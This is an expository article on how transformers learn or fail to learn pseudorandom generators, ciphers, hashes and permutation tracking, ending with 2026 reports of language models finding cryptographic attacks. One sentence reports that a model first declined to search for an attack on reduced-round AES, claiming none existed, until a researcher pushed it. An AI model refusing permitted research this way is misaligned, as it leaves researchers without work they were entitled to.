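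Another head estimated the modulus from the largest numbers so far. When Tao and colleagues replaced its output with that from a sequence with modulus 1,024, the model often predicted numbers below 1,024, even though the true modulus was 2,048. The estimate did not have to be exact, and they hypothesize that the model corrected it using the low bits it copied. In one example, the estimate was 2,033. The model was copying the lowest five bits, which fits a modulus divisible by 32, and the nearest multiple of 32 is 2,048.

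### Scrambling the hidden state

Permuted congruential generators, or PCGs, hide the weak low bits. They run an LCG internally and output only a scrambled part of its state. Tao and Barkeshli concentrated on a type that works as follows with a 16-bit state and an 8-bit output:

1. Suppose the hidden state is 10110010 01100111. Shifting it right by eight places puts the left half over the right half, and XORing the two gives 11010101.
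2. The first three bits of the state are 101, which is 5 in binary.
3. Rotating 11010101 to the right by five places, with bits that leave on the right re-entering on the left, gives the output 10101110.

The LCG then updates the unscrambled state. The XOR combines the lowest bit, which has a period of only 2, with a bit that has a period of 512. The rotation depends on the top three bits, so it gives every output bit the full period of 65,536. PCGs can pass BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, with a 49-bit state, while plain LCGs need 88 bits.

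Four-layer transformers predicted each of several PCG types almost perfectly after 128 numbers, even with multipliers and increments that were not in the training data. A single model trained on all the types together was more than 90 per cent accurate after 512 numbers. It was not given the type of generator behind each sequence, but by the 128th number its internal activity clearly differed between types.

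Tao and Barkeshli also tested LCGs that reveal only the top bits of their state, without XOR or rotation. With a 16-bit state and a single visible bit, the model predicted the 256th number with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It could not have copied the answer from earlier in the sequence, because the top bit takes 65,536 steps to repeat. The earlier bits did in principle contain ample information, since the multiplier, increment and seed total only 45 bits.

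### The square-root law

For permuted congruential generators (PCGs) with moduli from 2¹⁴ to 2²², models needed a context of half the square root of the modulus to reach 90 per cent accuracy, which is 128 numbers at 2¹⁶ and 1,024 at 2²². The largest run trained a model with 52 million weights on a dataset of about 5.4 billion tokens, and the model reached 93 per cent accuracy after 1,279 numbers of context.

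The periods of the hidden bits may explain this threshold. After 128 steps of a 16-bit LCG, the lowest seven bits of the state repeat and the eighth flips, so the model has an earlier output whose hidden low half differs from the current one only in that bit. The same happens after √m/2 steps for any state with an even number of bits. Accuracy also jumps at powers of two, as it does for plain LCGs, but Tao and Barkeshli did not determine which leftover patterns the model uses.

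About five outputs contain enough information to identify the constants and the state, but finding them by brute force takes about 3.75 × m^2.5 operations, or more than 10¹⁷ when m = 2²². By the paper's formulas, the trained model needs only about 8 × 10¹⁰ operations per sequence, but its last training stage alone took about 10¹⁹. Training and running the model therefore take less compute than brute force only if the model predicts about ninety sequences or more.

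### Smaller generators as a curriculum

Training from random weights failed at a modulus of 2²⁰ within the available budget. After 75,000 steps, accuracy at the 640th number was 4 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. A second run started from a model that had already learned 2¹⁸. It initially drew 1 per cent of its training sequences from that smaller modulus and reduced the share to zero over the first 50,000 steps. After 75,000 steps at 2²⁰, the resulting model reached 97 per cent accuracy, and it became the starting point for the 2²² model.

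Most of the benefit came from the starting weights. Mixing in easier sequences without them shortened the flat phase only partly.

The embeddings help explain why the starting weights carry over. In the models trained on the rotating PCG, they grouped 8-bit numbers that are rotations of one another, such as 00001111, 00011110 and 11110000. The main direction of variation tracked the number of zeros, and the second tracked the number of separate runs of zeros, with the first and last bits treated as adjacent. Neither quantity changes under rotation, so the model can compute both without the amount by which the generator rotated its output. The same groups appeared at larger moduli, so a model initialised from one trained at a smaller modulus does not have to learn them again. But the four leading directions account for only about 15 per cent of the variation, so much of the representation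 remains unexplained.

NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical computing, uses a PCG with a 128-bit state and 64-bit outputs by default. Half the square root of 2¹²⁸ is 2⁶³, so the law would require about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers of context, which would take up 74 exabytes. This is an extrapolation from moduli no larger than 2²². The context needed to beat guessing by a fixed factor grew more slowly, roughly as the cube root of the modulus, but would still be trillions of numbers at 2¹²⁸.

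The extrapolation applies only to transformers that keep using the same kind of method. Tao and Barkeshli cite a 2020 attack by Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues that recovers the state of this generator from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack requires knowing the multiplier, the modulus and the scrambling steps, whereas the transformers had to infer everything from data.

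### Xorshift and the Mersenne Twister

Other common generators use only shifts and XORs. One of them, xorshift128, stores four 32-bit numbers and outputs each new one unchanged. Anyone who knows the rule can therefore read its entire state from four consecutive outputs, as *Recovering the state of xorshift128* (2026) demonstrates. In *Cracking Random Number Generators using Machine Learning*, Hassan (2021) trained a network with one hidden layer and about 165,000 weights to predict the next number from the previous four. After training on about two million numbers, the network predicted 100,000 from a different seed without error.

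In xorshift128, each output bit is the XOR of three to six of the 128 input bits, so the network had learned 32 sparse parities at once. For a six-bit parity on 128 bits, the n^(k−1) estimate for a single neuron gives about 34 billion examples, far more than Hassan used. Learning all the output bits together may have helped, since some share inputs. Output bit 11, for example, depends on six input bits, two of which are among the four that determine output bit 0. Hassan did not test this explanation but noticed that the network's connections for bit 11 were less clear-cut than those for the other bits.

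The Mersenne Twister has a much larger state of 624 32-bit words. It computes each new word from three earlier ones and scrambles it before output. In the second part of *Cracking Random Number Generators using Machine Learning*, on the website of the security company Fox-IT, Hassan trained one small network to compute the new word and another to undo the scrambling. Neither made an error on a million words from a new seed. But Hassan took the positions of the three earlier words from the source code and trained the networks on internal states, so the networks did not have to find those positions among hundreds of earlier outputs. Abdolrahimi Zarnagh and Motazedifard (2026) also perfectly predicted later states with a network that works with the generator's state, in *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis*.

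Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, show that transformers can run both older generators by constructing weights with which one layer runs an LCG, and 17 layers with a chain of thought run the Mersenne Twister. Their experiments give less evidence about whether transformers can learn the generators from data, because the near-perfect accuracy they report for the Mersenne Twister is on training sets of 256 to 4,096 numbers, which a 12-layer network could memorise.

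### What the measures predicted

K^t and logical depth do not predict the failure at modulus 2²⁰. The multiplier, increment and seed of a PCG take 45 bits at 2¹⁶ and 57 bits at 2²⁰, and each output takes about six integer operations in both cases. Yet a model learned to predict the smaller generator after 50,000 steps of direct training, while 75,000 steps barely improved predictions on the larger one. An epiplexity estimate from the failed run would have classified the data as almost pure noise, although the same architecture predicted them well when trained from better starting weights.

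The cases where models learned the generator differ from those where they did not in how much usable statistical structure the context contains and in whether the model had easier instances to start from. A secure generator leaves no usable structure. Anyone who knows the rule of an LCG or PCG can calculate the periods of its hidden bits before training. These periods help explain how much context the models needed, but they do not predict how long training will plateau or whether a curriculum will shorten the plateau.

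Leftover structure also has to appear often enough to affect the loss. *Some Patterns of Duplications in the outputs of Mersenne Twister* (2025) reports that if the generator's outputs 396 and 623 places after some position are equal, then the outputs 792 and 1,246 places after that position are also equal half the time, compared with about once in four billion for random 32-bit numbers. But the first match also happens only about once in four billion positions, so a predictor that knew this pattern would reduce its average loss by less than a hundred-millionth of a bit per number, far too little to stand out from the noise in a training batch.

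## Ciphers and hash functions

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Computing a hash takes a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody has published a way to recover a random text from its SHA-256 hash that is much faster than guessing. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) describes a hypothetical list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. Whoever made the list started with the texts and computed the hashes. A next-token predictor sees each hash first, so it can predict the text only by inverting the hash.

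### What the hash example establishes

Suppose each text is a password drawn at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, and its hash is 256 bits long. An ideal predictor has a total loss of about 128 bits per entry, whether the password or the hash comes first. When the hash comes first, nearly all of that loss is on the hash, because only 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes can occur. In that order, a predictor that cannot invert the function loses 256 bits on the hash and 128 on the password, for a total of 384. When the password comes first, a predictor that can compute the function loses only 128 bits.

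Yudkowsky was answering the claim that a model trained to imitate human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. A model reaches the lowest possible loss only if it predicts every token that the earlier ones determine, and human text contains many tokens that its writers could produce but not predict. Besides hashes, Yudkowsky mentions text that gives the product of two primes before the primes themselves, and scientific papers, whose results come from experiments. A predictor with the lowest possible loss would therefore need abilities that the writers lacked.

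This reasoning is correct, and it refutes the claim that human ability sets a ceiling on the task. But it describes an ideal predictor, and several commenters on the essay objected that we can tell little about what training will produce from the minimum of a loss function. One pointed out that a perfect predictor would have to complete a sentence asking for the prime factors of an encryption key, and saw no reason to think that a network of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of text, could ever do so. A defender of the essay replied that the argument requires only cases in which a model with roughly human abilities could still lower its loss by inferring more than a person could.

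The defence works for results sections but not for hashes. A model that becomes slightly better at judging experiments will predict their results slightly better, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. Designers of hash functions try to remove that slope. Changing one bit of the input flips about half the output bits with no usable pattern, so a nearly correct guess at the password produces a hash that looks unrelated to the right one. Inverting the function would lower the loss by 256 bits per entry, but no small change to the weights is likely to lower it measurably.

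The example also requires texts that are hard to guess. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes a case in which the text was guessed. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, had posted the hash of an unpublished paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono used the AI models Gemini and Fable to recover the title by trying plausible titles until one matched the hash. If a model gives the right title a probability of one in a billion, about a billion guesses should be enough, and a graphics card can hash that many short strings in seconds. A language model is no better than anyone else at guessing a random password.

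### Turning a test into a predictor

Any efficient predictor that beats chance on a generator's output is also a test for randomness. Andrew Yao proved the converse in 1982 by turning a successful test into a next-bit predictor.

Suppose a test accepts 60 per cent of a generator's million-bit outputs but only 50 per cent of random strings. If the first i bits of a string come from the generator and the rest are coin flips, the acceptance rate goes from 50 per cent when i is zero to 60 per cent when i is a million. At some position, replacing one more coin flip with a generator bit must therefore raise the rate by at least one ten-millionth.

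To predict the generator's bit at that position, we guess it at random, fill in the later bits with coin flips and run the test. If the test accepts, we keep the guess, and otherwise we switch it. The result is correct with probability at least 1/2 + 10⁻⁷. In theory this is enough to break the generator, because security requires that every efficient predictor's advantage shrink faster than any fixed power of the length. But the advantage would go unnoticed in a training run, because it lowers the loss on that bit by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits.

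### Functions that no efficient learner can find

Ciphers also provide examples of functions that are hard to learn from labelled data. In the RSA cipher, anyone can encrypt a number m by computing, for instance, m³ mod N, where the public number N is the product of two secret primes. The known efficient ways to recover m on an ordinary computer require the primes. Suppose each training example is an encrypted number, labelled by whether m is odd. A short, fast program can compute the label if it contains the primes.

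An efficient learner that predicted these labels noticeably better than chance would break the cipher. An attacker could choose random numbers, encrypt them with the public N, and label each result by whether the original number was odd. The attacker could then train the learner on these examples and apply it to an intercepted message. Cryptographers have proved that anyone who can reliably beat chance at guessing whether m is odd can recover all of m.

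In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used this kind of argument to prove that if RSA or certain related systems are secure, no efficient algorithm can learn all small Boolean formulas, finite automata or constant-depth threshold circuits, even with accuracy slightly better than guessing. Constant-depth threshold circuits closely resemble neural networks with few layers. Unlike the statistical query bound for sparse parity, their result covers every efficient learner, whatever its architecture or training method, but it depends on the unproved assumption that the cipher is secure.

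Later results use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding two points in a lattice that are very close together seems to be hard. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov proved in 2009 that if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of many half-spaces, even though a network with one hidden layer can easily represent them. In 2021, Min Jae Song and colleagues obtained a similar result for a single neuron that outputs a cosine, when the labels contain a little noise. Without noise, an algebraic method based on lattices can learn the neuron, much as elimination solves parity only when every label is correct.

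### Universal prediction and K^t

In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin studied whether one efficient method could predict every efficiently generated source almost as well as the ideal predictor. Apart from technical conditions, such a method exists if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

If one-way functions exist, a secure pseudorandom generator with a random seed efficiently produces data on which every efficient predictor does far worse than the ideal one.

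For the other direction, suppose that we could efficiently invert every fast function, choosing at random among all the inputs that give a certain output. A source is a fast program that turns random bits into text. To predict what follows a given passage, we would find random bits that make the program produce the passage, run the program on them and record the next token. Over many repetitions, the token frequencies would approach the ideal predictor's probabilities. If we didn't know the program, we could treat it as part of the random input, which would add roughly the program's length in bits to the total loss.

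Therefore, no advance in architecture or training can produce an efficient predictor that is nearly ideal on every source, unless most of modern cryptography is impossible. The theorem does not show which natural sources are hard. Ordinary text could contain very little cryptographic structure, in which case a predictor could do well on it while failing on every cipher.

Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when K^t is hard to compute on a noticeable fraction of strings. Secure generators explain only one direction of this theorem. For the other direction, Liu and Pass constructed a function that takes a number ℓ and a string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and the result.

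Anyone who could invert this function could compute K^t(x) by searching for a one-bit program that outputs x, then a two-bit program, and so on. The length of the first program they found would be K^t(x). Inverting only typical outputs is enough to compute K^t on most strings, because any n-bit string has a program of n bits plus a constant that simply prints it, so random strings are not rare among the function's outputs. So if K^t is hard to compute on a noticeable fraction of strings, the function must be hard to invert at least some of the time, and a standard construction turns it into a fully one-way function.

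This limits how well K^t can forecast learning. Whoever wrote the generator knows that its output has a short, fast description, but if one-way functions exist, no efficient procedure can reliably determine whether an arbitrary dataset has one.

### A positive theorem about next-token prediction

In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove that minimising next-token loss yields a model whose longer outputs are also hard for a small program to distinguish from real text. The program takes a prefix and the k tokens after it, and classifies those tokens as the model's continuation or the true one. This result seems at first to conflict with the limits above.

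The proof extends Yao's idea from random bits to language. If a test has an advantage of ε, we can improve the model by making continuations the test identifies as false less likely. This lowers the average loss by at least ε²/4k per token. For ε = 0.1 and k = 40, the reduction is about 0.00006 natural units, or 0.00009 bits. We can therefore train a model of one size to its minimum loss, then do the same with a slightly larger one, and neither training run needs access to the test. If the loss falls by less than this amount, no test of the permitted size can have an advantage of ε against the smaller model, because the improved version would fit within the larger size and have a lower loss than the larger model.

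The theorem concerns recurrent networks, which carry a working memory from token to token and, in this version, can update it many times between tokens. It assumes that training actually minimises the expected loss over the whole data distribution, and Cao and Vempala do not prove that gradient descent can do this. The tests must be small recurrent networks with a limited running time. The model's size grows only polynomially with k, but the bound on its running time contains the factor

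(k × 2ᵏ) raised to a power proportional to k/ε².

For k = 40 and ε = 0.1, that is about 4 × 10¹³ raised to a power proportional to 4,000.

The hash example shows why running time matters. Given a hash followed by a password, a small, fast test can hash the password and check that the result matches the given hash. For a long list of such pairs and a small enough ε, the theorem therefore guarantees a fairly small network that usually outputs matching passwords. This is consistent with the existence of one-way functions because the network may run long enough to try every password. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a language model with fixed compute per token.

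Cao and Vempala give a similar example. They prove that, if factoring is hard, language models with bounded compute must fail to complete "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ..." once the numbers are large enough. Producing realistic text of this kind is much easier than predicting it, because a program that is free to choose the number can pick the primes first and multiply them.

### Networks trained on cipher data

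Most modern ciphers scramble a block of data by applying a simple operation, called a round, many times. Researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how quickly statistical traces of the input disappear. Speck32/64, a small cipher published by the US National Security Agency in 2013, has 22 rounds and encrypts blocks of 32 bits with a 64-bit key.

In 2019, Aron Gohr trained a neural network to distinguish between two kinds of encrypted block pairs, using versions of the Speck cipher with fewer rounds. The original blocks differed in one chosen bit in half the pairs and were unrelated in the rest. The network trained on ten million pairs, each encrypted under a new random key. Its accuracy was 93 per cent after five rounds, 79 per cent after six and 62 per cent after seven. A conventional method that used the complete statistics of the differences between encrypted blocks reached 91,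 76 and 59 per cent.

Ordinary training failed at eight rounds. Gohr reached 51.4 per cent accuracy by first training the network on an easier problem, five rounds with a starting difference that often appears partway through the longer version. Once the network is trained, about 5,000 pairs are enough to detect an advantage that small, but the last stage of training used a billion. This is another case where a rule takes much less work to apply than to find, and where a curriculum narrows the gap.

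Gohr's network learned a statistical trace common to all keys. It could not have memorised a key, because every pair used a different one. A separate program then guessed parts of an unknown key, partly decrypted the data with each guess and used the network to measure which guess left the strongest trace. This attack recovered keys for 11 rounds with computation equivalent to about 2³⁸ encryptions, compared with 2⁴⁶ for the best earlier method. Zhenzhen Bao and colleagues extended the approach to 13 rounds in 2022. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists a conventional attack on 14 rounds that would take about 2⁶¹ steps. No published attack of either kind comes close to the full 22 rounds.

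A second series of experiments did extract secrets directly from data. They concern learning with errors (LWE), a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005 that underlies much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. Each example consists of a list a of random numbers and a single number b. To get b, we multiply each entry of a by the matching entry of a secret list s, add up the products, add a small random error and take the remainder modulo q. With q = 17, s = (1, 0, 1) and a = (5, 11, 9), the sum is 14, and an error of 1 gives b = 15. Noisy parity is the same problem with q = 2.

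In the 2022 project SALSA, Emily Wenger and colleagues trained transformers to predict b from a for a single fixed secret. After training, they changed one entry of a at a time. If the prediction stayed the same, the matching entry of the secret was probably zero. The attack used millions of examples and recovered secrets with up to 128 entries, at most four of them nonzero. Its 2023 successor, PICANTE, reached 350 entries, 60 of them nonzero, and needed only about 1,400 original examples. Two later versions, VERDE and FRESCA, extended the attack to secrets with 512 and then 1,024 entries, few of them nonzero.

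Much of this progress came from preprocessing the data with a conventional algorithm that combines examples so that most entries of a become small. The sums then rarely exceed q and wrap around, so b is usually an error plus a linear function of a whose coefficients are the secret. The VERDE experiments confirmed that recovery succeeded mainly when most sums did not wrap around. When they wrap around, a small change in a can move b from one end of its range to the other, and the network gets very little usable signal.

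A 2024 benchmark, also led by Wenger, compared the transformer with Cool and Cruel, a method that uses the same preprocessing but replaces the network with guessing and simple statistics. For the smallest version of Kyber, the cipher behind a current encryption standard, the two methods recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries out of 512 in 28 to 36 hours. A real secret for this version has about 350 nonzero entries. Eshika Saxena and colleagues have since trained on a mix of easier and harder examples with a modified loss, and recovered secrets that they rated twice as hard as those in earlier work, but these attacks are still far from recovering real keys.

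### Models that read the specification

In 2026, language models found new attacks on ciphers in a different way, by reading the designs, reasoning about them in text, running experiments and writing programs.

Fluri and colleagues collected 191 tasks, most based on schemes submitted to competitions run by NIST, the US standards institute. The model receives a scheme's source code and must submit a program that breaks the scheme. An automatic checker runs the program against newly generated secrets, so memorising one key does not help. Five models each broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 broke the most.

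Only a few of the other 142 schemes had a published practical attack. The models broke between 24 and 61 of them in at least one version, usually a version the researchers had deliberately weakened. They broke 14 at full strength, but ten of these attacks exploited programming errors and two exploited gaps in the specifications. The other two, against SpoC and KINDI, revealed new flaws in the designs. Two models independently recovered SpoC's full 128-bit key after only two requests to the encryption system.

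The models probably succeeded on already broken schemes partly by recalling published attacks. To test this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a signature scheme whose weakness became public only after the models' training data ended. Four of six models recovered its secret in at least one setting, and none of them used the stronger of the two published methods. When models failed, they had usually identified the right weakness but had not produced a working program in time.

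Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports deeper attacks by Claude Mythos Preview. The first was on HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. In about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model reduced the estimated number of steps needed to recover a key of the smallest size from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the original security, but it would also reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. A cryptographer's blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

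The second attack was on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher, reduced from ten rounds to seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack, but it still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations and the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks, so nobody could carry it out. The model at first declined to look for an attack on the grounds that none could be found, but it made progress after a researcher told it to aim for new ideas. The model also found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. That attack uses fewer than 2³⁰ encryptions and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer, while the best published one needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of blocks.

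On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the work of an internal research version of Claude. One of them is the paper whose title DeBono had guessed. It gives a quantum algorithm for lattices with a particular algebraic structure, which the NIST standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, use to save space and time. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, the running time is roughly

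n^(poly(k) × log n),

where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k.

For a fixed k, the number of operations grows far more slowly than an exponential. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ operations at n = 256 and only 2¹⁰⁰ at n = 1,024. The real number at n = 256 is much higher because of k and the constants. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than earlier attacks need. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the standards use fixed component sizes of 256 to 1,024, while the attack's advantage appears only at extremely large sizes.

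ML-KEM and ML-DSA also increase their security by raising k while n stays at 256, and the computation the attack needs grows exponentially with a polynomial in k. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a later comment in which Aaronson concluded that the effect on these systems might depend strongly on whether someone can improve this part of the algorithm. The same research found no faster attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no faster quantum attacks on systems without the extra structure. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three papers' results support the security of lattice-based encryption.

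### What the new attacks change

In the experiments on LWE, gradient descent put information about one particular secret into the weights. The language models' weights did not change while they worked on HAWK or AES, and contained no information about the keys they would later attack. Instead, the models wrote programs that work on any key. The models gained this ability through training, so gradient descent can produce a system that finds a weakness in a cipher even where gradient descent itself cannot find a key from encrypted data.

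Searching for a key gives little feedback, because a guess is usually either right or useless. An idea about a cipher's design can be partly right, and a researcher or a model can tell by testing it on fewer rounds, trying it on smaller parameters or proving part of it. These checks require the cipher's specification, so a network trained only on encrypted blocks would also have to discover the cipher.

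One-way functions may still exist despite these attacks. The theorems of Impagliazzo and Levin and of Liu and Pass rule out universal prediction if even a single one-way function exists, so another candidate can replace a broken one. The blog post on Anthropic's July results argues that ordinary ciphers such as AES are safer candidates than public-key systems, because their designers can make them as messy as they like. Public-key systems need a mathematical structure that lets the key's owner undo the encryption, and an attacker can try to exploit that structure.

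Results on the hardness of learning depend on the particular problem they assume to be hard. Shor's 1994 algorithm would already let a large quantum computer break RSA, so the RSA version of Kearns and Valiant's argument limits only learners on ordinary computers. Klivans and Sherstov's result on half-spaces assumes the hardness of problems on lattices without special structure, which the new quantum algorithm does not affect.

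In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which any algorithm for a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables needs time exponential in n in the worst case. The new algorithm is faster on large enough inputs, but Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. One-way functions require only that inversion take more than polynomial time, so they can exist whether or not the hypothesis holds.

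New attacks can change what we know about a dataset. Consider blocks encrypted with 13 rounds of LEA, with a new random key for each dataset and plaintexts of the kind Anthropic's attack needs. Before the attack, cryptographers would have expected no practical predictor to distinguish this data from noise. A program that includes the attack can recover the key from about a billion blocks and then predict the rest. The data's time-bounded entropy, for a budget of about an hour of desktop computing, had always been low, but nobody knew it. A security assumption is therefore a forecast of what any efficient predictor can do, and a single program can prove it wrong without making the key any easier for gradient descent to find.

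## Composing permutations: computations with many serial steps

Five people, A to E, stay in five numbered rooms, and a document lists a thousand events such as "the people in rooms 2 and 5 swap". The task is to work out who ends up in which room. Each swap is simple, and a person can find the answer by updating a list of five names. Unlike a cipher, the task involves no secret. But each swap acts on the result of the earlier ones, and a transformer that has to answer immediately has only a limited number of layers.

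A permutation is a rearrangement of the objects, and composing two permutations means applying one after the other. Five objects have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations, so a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries gives the result of every composition. A program that tracks the objects needs at most this table and one lookup per event, so the task is simple and shallow by the standards of K^t and logical depth.

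### Many steps, few rounds

Adding up a million numbers with a running total takes 999,999 additions, one after another. With enough processors, we can instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, and finish in 20 rounds. The pairing works because addition is associative, meaning the grouping does not affect the result.

Composition of permutations is associative too. Suppose the people in rooms 1 and 2 swap, then the people in rooms 2 and 3 swap. The person who started in room 1 ends up in room 3, the person from room 2 in room 1, and the person from room 3 in room 2. We can therefore combine these two events before we know who was in which room. Combining a thousand events this way takes ten rounds.

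Logical depth doesn't capture this difference, because it measures the running time of a program that performs its steps in sequence. A computation that takes long in sequence may need only a few parallel steps, so we need a separate measure of serial depth.

### TC⁰ and NC¹

Theorists measure serial depth with circuits, which are networks of simple gates arranged in layers. All gates in a layer work at the same time, so the number of layers is the number of serial steps. This section uses two classes of problems, both solvable by circuits with only polynomially many gates.

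A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it, however long the input. Each gate may have any number of inputs, and some gates can output the majority value of their inputs. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists sorting, multiplication and division among the problems in this class.

In NC¹, the number of layers may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, but each gate reads at most two inputs. NC¹ contains every problem in TC⁰, and most theorists believe it contains others too, but nobody has proved this.

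In 1986, David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. His proof represents a true statement as a shuffle that moves all five objects around one cycle, and a false statement as leaving them in place. To compute "P and Q", we do P's shuffle, do Q's shuffle, undo P's and then undo Q's. If either statement is false, the other's two moves cancel, and the objects end up where they started. If both are true, the moves don't cancel, because the order of the shuffles matters, and for well-chosen shuffles the result is another cycle of all five objects.

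That result can then be an input to the next "and". Each level multiplies the number of moves by four, so a formula with ten levels becomes a list of about a million moves, and a circuit with log n layers becomes a list of polynomial length. A TC⁰ circuit that tracked five objects through lists of every length would therefore solve every problem in NC¹, making TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class. The construction fails with only four objects, because the moves always cancel completely after three levels of nesting.

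A transformer with a fixed number of layers is in TC⁰. Its attention heads compute weighted averages over earlier positions, and its other parts do arithmetic at single positions. Threshold circuits can do each of these operations in a fixed number of layers if the numbers have limited precision. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites proofs of membership in TC⁰ for transformers and for state-space models such as Mamba, which carry a fixed-size memory along the sequence. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such model can track five objects through lists of every length. The argument does not give the length at which any particular model starts to fail.

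| Task on an input of length n | Steps on one processor | Circuit layers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Add n numbers | About n | A fixed number |
| Track three objects through n moves | About n | A fixed number |
| Track five objects through n moves | About n | About log n, and no fixed number if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows from if-then rules | About n | More than any fixed power of log n, if P and NC differ |

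The number of steps in the second column barely varies, so K^t and logical depth cannot separate these tasks. The size of the rule does not separate them either. A dial with 120 positions has as many states as there are orderings of five objects, and its table of combined turns also has 14,400 entries. But a TC⁰ circuit can find the dial's final position by adding up all the turns.

### Shortcuts

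In 2022, Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied how a transformer with few layers can imitate a process with many steps. They used the word "shortcut" for any method that needs far fewer layers than the process has steps. Every process with a finite number of states has a shortcut that combines steps in pairs, so the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Some processes have a shortcut with a constant number of layers. Whether permutations have one depends on a property called solvability, which the rearrangements of three or four objects have but those of five lack.

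The three-object case shows how a constant-depth shortcut works. If we place the objects at the corners of a triangle, every rearrangement is a rotation, a flip, or a flip followed by a rotation. A flip reverses the direction in which rotations count. A circuit can first count the flips up to each move, which determines whether that move's rotation counts forwards or backwards. It can then add up the signed rotations and take the remainder after division by three. This takes two rounds of counting, however long the list of moves is.

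*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) improved the logarithmic result of Liu and colleagues, whose construction needs different weights for each input length and leaves out standard parts of the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses one set of weights for all lengths. It repeats a block of eight layers about log₂ n times and then applies nine final layers. Much of their proof is a seven-layer routine for dividing small integers, which helps the model route information between positions.

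This recipe uses 65 layers for a list of 100 moves and 89 for a list of 1,000. That many layers is enough, but trained networks succeed with far fewer. Merrill and Sabharwal also found that the depth needed for transformers to learn hard tasks of this kind grew with the logarithm of the length.

Adding layers is also the most efficient way to handle longer lists. Merrill and Sabharwal proved, assuming the usual conjectures, that a network with a fixed number of layers would need its width to grow faster than any power of n.

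### What trained transformers do

Training does not necessarily find the weights these constructions use. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, generated a million random lists of 100 permutations, for three objects and for five, and held back a tenth of the lists for analysis. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further to give the objects' order after each permutation.

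The models learned to do this almost perfectly for lists of up to about 100 permutations. To find out how, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a list and ran the model again. They then restored the original internal activity for the first part of the list, one layer at a time, and checked whether the original answer came back. If it did not, the answer no longer depended on that part of the list at that layer. The length of the part that no longer mattered grew exponentially from layer to layer, as we would expect if the model combines permutations in pairs, then in fours, then in eights. A simple classifier that read the final order from the internal activity also succeeded on exponentially longer lists at later layers.

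Some of the models also used parity as a heuristic. Each permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps, so the total number of swaps in a list determines whether the final order is even or odd, which rules out 60 of the 120 orders. These models had attention heads in their early layers that detected odd permutations, and they learned the parity for the whole length of the list before they learned the order. They could learn a parity over 100 positions because the training data also give the answer for every shorter list.

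Li and colleagues found no sign that any model simulated the list one permutation at a time. They also found no sign that any model used the constant-depth shortcut for three objects, although a transformer can represent it. The existence of a shortcut was therefore not enough for training to produce it.

Which of the two methods a model learned depended on its architecture, its starting weights and sometimes only on the order of the training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly. Pythia models tended to learn the plain pairing method if they had trained on text first, and the parity version if they started from random weights. Li and colleagues could also steer the result by changing what a model learned first. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity version, while those that first trained on sequences with simple topic statistics always learned the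 plain method. Models that learned the plain method usually trained faster and worked on longer lists.

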